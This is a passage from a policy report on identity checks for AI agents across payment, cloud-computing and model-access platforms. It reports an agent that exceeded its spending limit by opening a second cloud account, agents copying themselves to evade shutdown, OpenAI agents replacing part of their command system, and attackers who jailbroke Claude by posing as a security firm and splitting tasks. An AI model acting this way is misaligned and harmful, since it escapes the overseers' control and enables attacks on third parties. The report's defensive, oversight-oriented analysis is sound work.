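Visa and the payment-software firms BILL and Billtrust have gone further by moving real money in a pilot. Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026) reported the pilot on 20 October. Many suppliers ask customers to pay through a website, so a company with fifty suppliers may need an employee to log in to fifty sites. In the pilot, BILL's agent visits the site instead. Billtrust, which works for the supplier, uses Visa's protocol to recognise the agent before letting it in, and BILL then pays an invoice the buyer has already approved.

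The agent presents a payment token instead of a shared password, and the companies have completed end-to-end transactions, according to FinWave Japan's *Visa、法人決済自動化に向けた3つの新機能を発表* (2026). This shows that two companies' systems can recognise an agent and take its payment. The pilot is weak evidence about fraud, because Billtrust was expecting BILL's agent and the reports give neither volumes nor error rates. It also leaves open the harder question of how much an agent should be able to spend by itself, since the buyer approves the invoice first.

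Demand for AI that pays bills may be limited at first. In a survey of 2,474 small and medium-sized businesses, 21% wanted their bank or other financial institution to offer it, while 31% wanted AI that keeps track of bills, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026).

The agent had more freedom in a purchase arranged by Visa and the Chinese payment company Lianlian. *Visa and Lianlian Take Agentic AI Into B2B Payments* (finews.asia) reports that Lianlian's agent compared suppliers, ordered a product sample and paid for it, within spending limits and approval rules that the business had set in advance. The companies describe it as the first live transaction of its kind between businesses in Greater China. A single sample purchase is too small a test to show how well the limits work.

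Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, tested an agent on a larger decision with the South Korean card company Hyundai Card. A company often needs to keep a minimum balance in each currency, and an employee has to notice when one runs low. Hyundai Card's agent watched a euro account in Frankfurt and could request a currency exchange to top it up. Daly says Kinexys checked the agent's identity and authority and compared each request with a mandate that Hyundai Card had signed. An agent at Kinexys then carried out the exchange, passed the request to a person or refused it.

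아이뉴스24 (2026), a South Korean news site, reported that the test used mock transactions between imaginary foreign subsidiaries. Hyundai Card designed the scenario and the limits on the agent's authority, while Kinexys built the agents and the identity checks. The two companies called the test a success, but the reports do not mention how many requests Kinexys received or whether anyone tried to get approval for a request that should have been rejected.

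Sending difficult requests to a person is sensible, and a bank could enforce a volume threshold the same way, by having a person review any request that takes a deployer's daily total above a set amount. The first phase could not test this properly because it involved only one agent on each side. Kinexys plans to let one agent deal with many in later phases, and will then have to decide whether ten requests just under the limit, from ten agents of the same company, should count as one request.

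## Checks on agents that rent cloud computing

Cloud companies, like banks, have trouble measuring a customer's total activity, because a deployer can divide a large operation among many small accounts. The US government has wanted cloud companies to identify their foreign customers since 2021. In 2023, researchers proposed fuller checks on the largest AI customers, those who train very large models. Such training can take tens of thousands of chips and several months, but an agent only has to run a model that somebody else has trained, and a single rented server may be enough for that.

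### Egan and Heim's scheme for the largest customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to run KYC checks on customers who use enough computing to train a leading model. One reason was that US export controls restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China but did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips over the internet. Renting is also easier to control than selling, because a cloud company can stop serving a customer at any time, but nobody can recall a chip after exporting it.

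The checks would start at a threshold of computing operations, initially about the number used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. Cloud companies could work out each customer's total from the chip-hours they bill, without looking at the customer's data. They would get a warning when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off any customer who reached it without completing the checks. The government would review the threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing.

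A customer above the threshold would give its registration details, name its directors and beneficial owners, and say broadly what it would use the computing for. It might also have to say who else would use the machines. The cloud company would check these answers against government registries, watch for changes in use and keep records of whom it had served or refused. It would report high-risk customers to the government, such as those that were on an export blacklist, had unclear funding, or asked for far more computing than today's leading models need. Officials could then order it to pause or stop the service. Egan and Heim also wanted substantial fines for cloud companies that deliberately broke the rules, because banks had largely ignored their own reporting duties until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

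Egan and Heim discussed agents in a footnote, where they imagined a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing so that it can copy itself. They wanted cloud companies to verify that whoever rents computing is a legitimate legal entity. This check would stop an agent with no company behind it, but the sham lamp company would pass it. They left the computing needed to run models for later work.

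### The US proposal of 2024 and what became of it

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule in January 2024 that combined two presidential orders. The first, issued in 2021 in response to foreign hackers using American servers, called for cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The second, issued in October 2023, added reports on foreign customers who trained large AI models.

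The identity checks had no computing threshold, so they would have applied to a foreign customer renting one small server. The definition of cloud services was broad enough to include proxy services and domain name lookups, as Slack, Duffy and colleagues noted in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. Cloud companies would also have had to ensure that their foreign resellers identified customers, according to the law firm Crowell. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* explained that the proposal left the Commerce Secretary to decide which models the reports on AI training would cover.

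The older, less discussed half of the proposal would have been more useful against agents, because a foreign criminal deploying a hacking agent would have had to give a name before renting any amount of computing. An American criminal would not have had to, and neither would a foreign one using an American shell company, unless the cloud company looked into who owned the shell company.

The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalised the rule or formally withdrawn it. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws based on a copy from March 2025, lists it as proposed. A presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the government revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and lists the 2021 order without mentioning any revocation. The department therefore still seems to have the authority to require identity checks,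 but the order behind the AI reports is no longer in force.

### What the law requires at the end of 2026

US cloud companies still have no general duty to verify who their customers are. Sanctions law bars them from serving certain people and companies, which gives them a reason to check names, but it does not prescribe a method.

Export law now goes further for some data centres abroad. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership from those places. Data centres that already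 served such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

Another US rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, lets Chinese companies apply to buy certain chips if they use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely. A Chinese data centre can therefore have a stricter duty to know its customers than an American one with the same chips. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, describes a bill that two congressmen introduced in June. The bill would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, but would not require them to.

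The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. EU cybersecurity law requires cloud companies to protect their own systems and report serious incidents. Neither law requires cloud companies to identify everyone who rents a server. China's Cybersecurity Law comes closer to a general rule, because it requires companies that provide network access to obtain their customers' real identities.

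### Why a training threshold misses agents

The 2023 US order set its threshold for reporting large models at 10^26 training operations. Suppose a deployer rents a server with eight AI chips, each of which does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In a day, the server does

8 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 2.8 × 10^20 operations

and to reach the threshold it would need

10^26 / (2.8 × 10^20) ≈ 360,000 days

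or roughly 1,000 years.

One such server can run a capable agent. Kimi K2.5, the Chinese model that can direct a hundred sub-agents, has about a trillion weights, which take up roughly 500 gigabytes when each is stored in half a byte. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips have more than 1,100 gigabytes of memory between them. If each chip costs $3 an hour, the server costs

8 chips × 730 hours × $3 ≈ $17,500 a month

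Rental prices vary a lot with the supplier and the length of the contract. The monthly bill would be about $11,700 at $2 a chip-hour and about $29,200 at $5. For comparison, 10^26 operations would cost about $200 million at $3 a chip-hour.

A server can also divide its time among many agents. If it produces 2,000 tokens a second in total and each agent needs an average of 40, it can run 50 agents at about $350 a month each. An operation with 1,000 agents would need 20 servers, costing $350,000 a month, and could run for 50 years before it reached the training threshold.

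The threshold in the November 2026 rule is much closer to this scale. It limits how much computing power customers can use at once, regardless of how long they use it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the figure as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 rates below 21,000, according to the law firm Pillsbury, so the threshold is equivalent to at least 571 such chips, or about 71 servers. BIS gives running advanced models, as well as training them, as a reason for the rule. But the 1,000-agent operation would be well below the threshold, and the rule would not apply to a deployer with headquarters in, say, Canada.

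Lowering Egan and Heim's threshold to one eight-chip server would undermine their case for the scheme, because it would cover many university groups and start-ups. They expected the cost to be low because only a few customers, all rich enough to afford it, would need checking, while most others would use far less computing. Another of their suggestions, light identity checks for all cloud customers and full investigations only for the largest, fits agents better. For a deployer renting its first AI server, a light check could mean verifying the company and one responsible person.

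Any rule based on the number of AI chips also misses an agent that uses a model through an API. The lamp maker's purchasing agent needs only a small, ordinary server for its harness, because the AI company supplies the chips that run the model.

### How an agent becomes a cloud customer

An agent can already buy cloud capacity if its deployer has an account. Cloud companies let customers' software start and stop servers through an API, and online shops have long used this to handle busy periods. Amazon's cloud also lets a customer's software create more accounts within the same organisation, all on one bill. The cloud company knows who pays, but an order from an agent looks much like an order from a simple script.

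Opening the first account is only slightly harder if the agent has access to its deployer's card and inbox, because the large cloud companies check little beyond whether someone will pay the bill. The lamp maker's runaway agent, which opened a second cloud account after reaching the spending limit on the first, would not have needed a false name.

Some sellers require less identification. Akash, a marketplace where server owners bid for customers' orders, has let people rent machines with a crypto wallet and no proof of identity. Server companies that accept x402 payments can do the same. These sellers are sure of payment but have nobody to contact if a server is used to attack a hospital.

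Large cloud companies could recognise agents run by honest customers at little cost by asking those customers to give each agent its own login key. The companies already let customers issue separate keys with limited permissions, so a customer could, for example, limit an agent to six servers and block it from creating accounts.

### What a cloud company can measure

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four things cloud companies could do for AI regulators: secure models against theft, keep records of who used how much computing, verify what customers report, and enforce rules by restricting access. It concludes that cloud companies can probably do much of this using billing information and basic technical data about how customers use the hardware, while keeping customers' code and data private.

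| Measure | What the cloud company can see | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | The number and type of chips, and for how long | The size of an operation | A hacking operation may be no larger than a busy chatbot |
| Accounts per deployer | Names, payment cards, phone numbers and login addresses | One customer posing as several | Borrowed names and new cards |
| Speed of growth | Changes in rented capacity | An agent that keeps adding copies | Successful start-ups grow quickly too |
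| Type of workload | How busy the chips are and how much data moves between servers | Whether a customer is training a model or running one | Both hostile and harmless agents run models |

Knowing the type of workload helps a scheme that monitors training but is nearly useless for finding hostile agents. Training keeps many chips busy together and moves a lot of data between them, while a server that runs a model answers separate requests as they arrive. Heim and colleagues think cloud companies can learn to distinguish these patterns, although customers might disguise them. Finding out which model a customer runs, or what the customer asks it to do, would generally require access to the customer's code and data. Some cloud companies also sell "confidential" machines that prevent the company from seeing that code and data.

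Speed of growth is a more promising signal. A hostile operation that started with one eight-chip server and doubled its servers every week would pass 71 in the seventh week, when it had 128. A rule that flagged three doublings in a row would catch it in the third week, at eight servers. The lamp maker's web shop would not trigger that rule by tripling its servers in December, but a start-up with a popular new product might.

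The cloud company could then ask where the money comes from. At 128 servers the bill would be about $2.2 million a month, and an honest start-up could point to investors or paying customers. This check would work poorly if the operation put every new server in a new account, so the company has to group accounts by deployer before it measures growth. Shared cards and phone numbers are good evidence that accounts belong together, while shared internet addresses are weaker because everyone in an office may use the same one.

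Cloud companies can also see where a server's traffic goes without reading what it contains. A server that tries to connect to thousands of strangers' machines in an hour is much more suspicious than one that uses a lot of chips. Security researchers also make connections like these, so the cloud company would still have to ask before assuming an attack.

### Responding to a suspect customer

The March 2026 proposal would have cloud companies respond in steps as the evidence against a customer gets stronger. Heim and colleagues propose a similar range of measures, from restricting a customer's access to disabling an AI system that spreads like a worm. In practice, a cloud company might take these steps:

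1. It asks the account holder to confirm recent orders, and blocks new servers until it gets an answer.
2. It suspends the login keys, so that nobody can use them to start or change servers. Servers that are already running continue to run.
3. It slows the chips or limits the network connection. A hostile agent can do less in an hour, and an honest web shop stays open.
4. It disconnects the servers from the network but leaves them switched on. This stops an attack and keeps the contents of memory for investigators.
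5. It shuts the servers down through its control software or, if that no longer works, cuts their electricity.

How sure the company should be before each step depends on the cost of a mistake. If p is the probability that the customer is hostile, H the harm the step would prevent and C the cost of taking it against an honest customer, the step is worthwhile when

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose the attack would cause $50,000 of harm. Disconnecting the lamp maker's servers for an hour costs the firm $500 in lost sales, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is more than about 1%. Cutting the power to a room that the firm shares with hundreds of other customers might cost $200,000, so the chance would have to be more than 80%. If the agent could shut down a hospital network, the harm would be far larger and the required chance much lower.

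The cloud company has little incentive to use this formula, because it loses revenue and goodwill when it stops an honest customer, while strangers bear most of the harm from an attack. It will probably wait too long to stop a suspicious customer unless the law or its contracts make it pay for part of that harm.

Going through the steps in order may also be a mistake, because an agent that found its login keys suspended could copy itself to another cloud before the company reached step four. If the company suspects that an agent is copying itself, it should disconnect the servers first and investigate afterwards. Cutting the power is useful mainly when the agent may have interfered with the controls. This is a realistic concern, since in July some of OpenAI's agents replaced part of the system that carried out their commands. But cutting the power destroys whatever was in memory, and it doesn't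 affect copies in other companies' data centres.

### Small rentals from many companies

Splitting work across cloud companies is much easier for agents than for someone training a model. Training works best on a large group of chips with fast connections between them, so splitting it over twenty companies would slow it down a lot. Agents can work separately and exchange short messages. If the deployer of 1,000 agents rented one server from each of twenty companies, each company would see a customer who spent a steady $17,500 a month.

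Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies share information to find customers who split their purchases among several providers. They mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies identify the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. US competition law may restrict such sharing, though regulators have said that exchanging information about cyber threats is generally acceptable. The method also works only if both companies hold the same identifier for the customer, such as a tax number, so it would miss a deployer who used a different shell company for each rental.

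Even if the companies found all twenty servers, that number would be normal for a medium-sized software firm. Identity checks would be more useful after the first attack. If a hospital reported the internet address that attacked it, the cloud company could find out who had rented the server and warn the other nineteen companies. This would be quick if the customer had given a true name. Otherwise, the company would still have a payment card and some login records to work from.

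### Resellers and stolen accounts

Resellers can hide who uses rented servers, just as they can hide who uses an agent with a valid credential. This problem has arisen on a far larger scale with Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported suspicions that Megaspeed had sold Chinese companies remote access to US chips. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its export blacklist in November over concerns that chips were reaching China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026). *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) used corporate records to connect the company to past Chinese state investment through a complicated network of other firms.

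Nvidia had good reason to look closely at Megaspeed, a major customer, yet questions about Megaspeed's ownership and its own customers became public only after it had the chips. A small reseller with twenty servers would attract much less attention. The 2024 proposal would have made foreign resellers identify their customers, but a cloud company would still need audits and a separate account for each of a reseller's clients, as a platform does when a reseller rents out agents.

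Identity checks don't help when a thief takes over an honest customer's account. Suppose someone steals a lamp maker's cloud login on a Friday evening and rents five eight-chip servers to run agents that hack a hospital. By Monday morning, 60 hours later, the bill is $7,200. The account has a verified owner and a good payment history, and the first evidence of who attacked the hospital points to the lamp maker.

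The change in behaviour is easy to see because the firm has never rented an AI chip. Cloud companies commonly give new accounts a low limit on these chips and make customers apply to raise it. For a customer like the lamp maker, they could keep the limit at zero until an owner approved an increase on a registered phone. The thief would then need the phone as well as the login, and the firm's own agent could not rent AI chips without that approval.

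## Model access scaled to cyber capability

An attacker who cannot rent AI chips can still pay a model provider to run a model on the provider's chips. The March 2026 proposal would make a provider's customer checks stricter as its models get better at hacking, regardless of how much the customer spends. This makes sense because the strongest models have made serious attacks very cheap.

### A break-in for $168

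AISI, the UK institute that tested models on hacking exercises in July, has since built a harder simulated company network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. The network follows many practices that security experts recommend, and its designers planted no weakness for models to find.

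OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the target in all 12 attempts without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, AISI reported that the best model at the time had completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network in three of ten attempts.

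The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that make the model refuse such work for ordinary customers. But even if only one attack in a hundred succeeded against real companies, each success would cost about $16,800 in model use, less than a month's rent for an eight-chip server.

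A spending threshold would miss an attack this cheap unless it were set low enough to flag ordinary customers too. A shop whose chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a month at two cents each spends $2,000 a month, nearly twelve times the $168 cost of the median break-in. A threshold of $168 would flag that shop and anyone who had paid for two months of a $100 ChatGPT subscription. Any fixed threshold would also become less useful with each model release, since the break-in cost less than half as much with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-6 Astra.

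### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

Providers sell their strongest models to ordinary customers but add safeguards that block dangerous requests. Customers who want some of those safeguards relaxed, usually because they test or defend networks professionally, face stricter identity checks.

OpenAI also has a general check on organisations, introduced in 2025, for access to its newest models. According to Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, a developer would probably have to show a government photo ID and prove that they belong to the organisation. An analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025) noted that the check verifies the organisation, not each person who uses its account.

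OpenAI's Daybreak programme for security work has two levels, Blue and Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They go through a government ID check and a KYC check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device used for logging in. Organisations have to describe themselves and their security work. OpenAI concedes in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that collecting this information will not prevent all misuse.

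Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists the basic documents required. An applicant needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

| Programme | Who can apply | What they must show | What approval unlocks |
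|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's organisation check | Organisations | A developer's photo ID and link to the organisation | The newest models, with ordinary safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | People and organisations | Government ID and a hardware key for individuals; details of their security work for organisations | Fewer refusals on several models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Enough about their identity and work to pass OpenAI's review | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and a specialised hacking model |
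| Anthropic's Defense Access | People and organisations | Photo ID, plus registration details for organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Organisations | The same, plus evidence of real security work | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits |
| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Organisations | The same, plus authority to test critical systems | Tests of systems such as power grids |

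The list of documents does not include the names of a company's owners, so the sham lamp company might pass the basic check. It would have much more trouble with Red Team Access, which requires a testing firm to have a credential such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm can instead show that it registered at least a year ago, employs two certified testers and has recently worked for a client. A criminal could fake or buy all of that, but it would cost far more than registering a company. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

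An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists grounds for refusal, including doubts about who an organisation's work is ultimately for and the risk that somebody could force the organisation to hand over its access. These grounds are closer to a bank's checks on beneficial owners, though Anthropic does not explain how it assesses them.

Customers who buy Claude through Google's cloud and want these tiers must link their Google project to an Anthropic account, pass Anthropic's check and agree to share data with Anthropic. For Google's own Gemini app, IT Brew mentioned only administrator controls in April 2025. Those controls let a company decide what its staff can do, but they don't verify the company itself.

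### Whether the checks cover agents

OpenAI and Anthropic verify account holders and restrict where they can use their access, but do not verify each agent. At OpenAI, the owner of an approved organisation switches on Daybreak for a specific project. Software with that project's key can then request reduced refusals, whether it is a simple script or a thousand agents. For GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest specialised model, OpenAI also accepts requests only from approved internet addresses.

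Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 approved users and Specialized Access to 25. The limits apply to people, so they are a poor guide to how many agents those people run. In Anthropic's developer console, customers in both tiers must turn off API keys, the long passwords that software normally uses. Anthropic recommends a system in which the customer's own cloud confirms the identity of the program making the request, and the program receives a short-lived credential. This can show which of the customer's programs is making the request, but not whether somebody has altered that program's instructions.

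Both companies combine the identity check with monitoring. Anthropic normally requires customers in the programme to let it keep their data, so that staff can review requests its software flags. Most customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service in Amazon's cloud, cannot join yet because Bedrock does not support that review.

### Rating a model and deciding who rates it

Access tiers based on cyber capability depend on the tests used to measure it, and a single test can mislead. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from another set of hacking tests, one part of which uses real software and hardware. On that part, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the hardest "Elite" group. Judged by these results alone, it would seem much weaker than its perfect record on Zero Energy suggests. The difficulty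 labels are also rough, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones.

A sensible rating would therefore combine short tasks that isolate particular skills, long attacks on simulated networks, and searches for unknown flaws in real software. Testers should give the model the best agent software available and switch off its safeguards, because someone may later find a way around them.

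OpenAI currently rates its own models. It calls a model's cyber capability "Critical" if the model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating when it launched the model in November, and AISI later said its own results supported the rating.

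That agreement is reassuring, but OpenAI has reasons to rate a model too low, which would mean fewer checks and more customers, or too high, which would help advertise it to security firms. An outside institute could have the power to raise a rating but not to lower it. It would need access to each model before release, as AISI had in this case.

### When an approved account becomes more capable

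A firm that a provider approved in September may be using a model that is much better at hacking by November. OpenAI handles this by tying approval to particular models. Customers approved for Daybreak Blue get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but if they switch to GPT-6.2 Astra, they get the ordinary safeguards until OpenAI approves their organisation for Red. Anthropic approves customers for a kind of work, and each tier then includes new models as they come out. When Anthropic introduced the tiers, it moved existing members into them without asking them to apply again.

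Anthropic's approach is more convenient for honest firms, but it relies on the original check having been strict enough for a model that did not yet exist. OpenAI's approach is safer when capability rises sharply, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

Better agent software is harder to handle because the customer may have written it, and the provider may not know it exists. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a model may get stuck halfway through a simulated attack because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep following a long plan. If planning is the problem, agent software that keeps better notes could help the same model finish the attack. Providers should therefore retest older models whenever agent software improves, and place a model in the higher tier when it comes close to qualifying.

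### A security firm with thirty clients

Suppose a provider uses these tiers:

| Tier | Placed there when the model, with safeguards off, | Check on customers who want fewer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot complete an attack on a weakly defended network | A means of payment |
| 2 | Completes that attack at least once in ten attempts | The organisation and one responsible person |
| 3 | Completes an attack on a hardened network at least once in ten attempts | Owners, proof of security work, and a mandate from each client |

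Claude Mythos Preview, which completed the attack on AISI's weakly defended network in three of ten attempts in April, would be in tier 2, and GPT-6 Astra would be in tier 3. Claude Opus 4.6 would be in tier 1, although it completed an average of 16 of that attack's 32 steps. A model that can do half of an attack is useful to someone who can do the rest, which is another reason to round up to the higher tier.

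A security firm with eight testers and thirty clients has tier 2 approval and runs 200 agents. When the provider releases a tier 3 model, the agents should stay on their current model until the firm passes the new check. The check may take a while. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but was running late in the autumn because of high demand.

A hospital then hires the firm to test its network. The firm's approval shows who is doing the testing, but not that the hospital agreed to it. So the hospital signs a mandate listing its network addresses and the dates of the test. It also proves that it controls its website by posting a code there that the provider chose. The provider relaxes its safeguards only for agents that present the mandate, and blocks requests to attack any target the mandate doesn't list.

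A dishonest firm could get round this. Its harness could swap the addresses in each message, so that commands the model wrote for the hospital went to a bank. The provider sees only the text that the harness sends, so it still needs to know who owns the firm. Anthropic's requirement that Red Team customers control their outgoing network connections is useful for the same reason. It also helps if the hospital's network contains a prompt injection, a particular danger for agents whose job is to read files on compromised machines.

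No provider's published rules go as far as this example. Anthropic requires in-house and government testing teams to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A firm that works for clients needs a separate approval for each service. In a "managed service", the firm's staff operate the model, and the client receives only finished work that those staff have reviewed.

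The review limits how many agents the firm can use. If each of the 200 agents produced one report a day and a tester needed 15 minutes to read it, the reviews would take 50 of the 64 hours that eight testers work in a day.

If the firm let the hospital's staff instruct the agents directly, the hospital would be a deployer that the provider had never verified, and the firm would be a reseller. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that work this way. OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak customers from using their access to serve clients, but it has a partner programme for security companies, the *Daybreak Defense Network*. Approved partners can use Blue or Red in products, managed services and client work, according to an OpenAI announcement carried by the trade publication Pipeline.

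### Attackers who claimed to be a security firm

The March proposal's main precedent is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, which depended on a false claim about identity. The attackers, probably working for the Chinese state, told Claude that it worked for a security company running defensive tests, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. People stepped in for a few important decisions, and the attackers broke into a few of their targets.

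Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and banned accounts as it identified them over the next ten days or so. Those ten days exclude the time the attackers were active before Anthropic noticed. That response would be too slow against today's models, because a single GPT-6.2 Astra agent working at the median speed in AISI's test could finish fifteen break-ins in ten days.

Stronger identity checks would probably have made the campaign harder. In 2025, Claude had to judge from the conversation whether its user worked for a security company. Under the current rules, a claim in a prompt does not relax safeguards. The attackers would have had to show an accreditation or a record of past work to get Red Team Access.

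The attackers might still have managed without approved access. Splitting an attack into harmless-looking tasks can get around safeguards that apply to everyone, so they could have tried it from ordinary accounts. A state can also set up a genuine security company or pressure one that already has approval. Anthropic did not sell its models in China, so the attackers had presumably already got past one check on their location.

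Verified names are most useful after the provider has found an attacker, because they make a ban harder to escape. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried twenty times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI refuses more requests and monitors more widely when it judges an account high-risk. But these measures do little good if the same person can open another account the next day with a new email address and a prepaid card.

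### Resold access and stolen accounts

An approved customer could sell its access to people who would not pass the check. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid this, and Anthropic treats unapproved services for outside customers as grounds for removal. People still try to resell access, and Zhang and colleagues tested some of these unofficial resellers. Limiting the number of users does little to prevent resale, because a reseller can send a thousand buyers' requests through one login.

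The provider can look for signs of resale in a firm's requests. A firm with thirty clients should test about thirty networks, so requests about 400 unrelated companies in a dozen languages would need an explanation. Mandates would make this check much easier because the provider could compare the targets with a list.

Stolen accounts are harder to spot because the real customer also does security work. Anthropic's Defense Access allows API keys that last up to seven days, and will stop allowing them on 15 December. In seven days, a thief using a model as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards could carry out ten break-ins in a row, or many more at once. Credentials that expire within minutes would help, unless the thief controls the customer's server and can keep requesting new ones.

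OpenAI's hardware keys protect individual accounts well, since a thief would have to steal the device too. An individual who removes the key can lose Daybreak approval and have to verify their identity again. OpenAI also had to withdraw access from some individual Blue accounts and ask the holders to verify again, after finding a technical fault in its verification process.

### Open-weight models a few months behind

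None of these checks apply to someone who has a copy of a capable model's weights. Many developers, most prominently Chinese ones, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer can't monitor what the model does or withdraw it. An attacker still needs chips to run the model, so any remaining check is up to whoever rents out the chips.

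In mid-2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the simulated network attack, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also thinks its tests may slightly underestimate the open models.

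The open models were also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Safeguards were hardly an obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but complied after the testers asked again a few times.

If the same lag applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November, a model of similar ability could become available for anyone to download between about March and June 2027. GPT-6 Astra came out earlier and also beat Zero Energy, so the date could be sooner. But the gap between open and closed models could also widen for a while. AISI warns that its figures do not show whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that closed models have made since April.

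A lead of a few months helps if defenders use it to find and fix flaws. Approved security teams can search their own software with the strongest model while most attackers have only weaker ones, and any flaw the teams fix stays fixed after the open models catch up. Anthropic aims to approve Defense Access in two days, which leaves nearly all of the lead for this work. The benefit goes mainly to organisations that install updates quickly. A hospital that takes a year to install them would still have the old flaws when a model able to exploit them became free to download.

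## Whether agent checks should be required by law

OpenAI and Anthropic could drop their identity checks on security customers tomorrow, and a rival could sell a similar model without any. Banks have no such choice, but the laws that make them identify customers do not mention agents. The argument for a legal duty that covers agents at all three kinds of platform has five premises:

1. An agent that could do great harm needs an account at a bank, a cloud company or a model provider.
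2. These platforms are few enough for governments to regulate.
3. Checks can tell acceptable agents from others.
4. Evading the checks is costly.
5. The benefits exceed the burden on honest deployers and platforms.

The argument also assumes that platforms would not run good enough checks without a law. This is plausible, because a hacking agent that gets past the checks mostly harms people outside the platform.

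### Whether dangerous agents need these accounts

A state or a rich criminal can run a downloaded model on their own chips without going through a platform. But an eight-chip server costs roughly $300,000, so the twenty servers that could run 1,000 agents would cost about $6 million to buy or $350,000 a month to rent, and most criminals would have to rent. Someone who steals a customer's login avoids opening an account but still depends on the platform. The premise that attackers need a platform is strongest for an operation that keeps growing and weakest for a small attack, which may need only a few hours on one server.

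Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell well over half of the world's cloud computing, and only a handful of companies offer the strongest models. Banks are far more numerous, with over 4,000 in the United States alone, but governments have supervised them for decades. But an offender needs only one seller that does not run checks, and there are many small server companies, some in countries that would not adopt the rule. Governments have some influence even there, because few companies make advanced AI chips. The US relies on this influence in its export rule of November 2026, which requires overseas data centres to investigate certain customers.

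### Whether the checks would stop anyone

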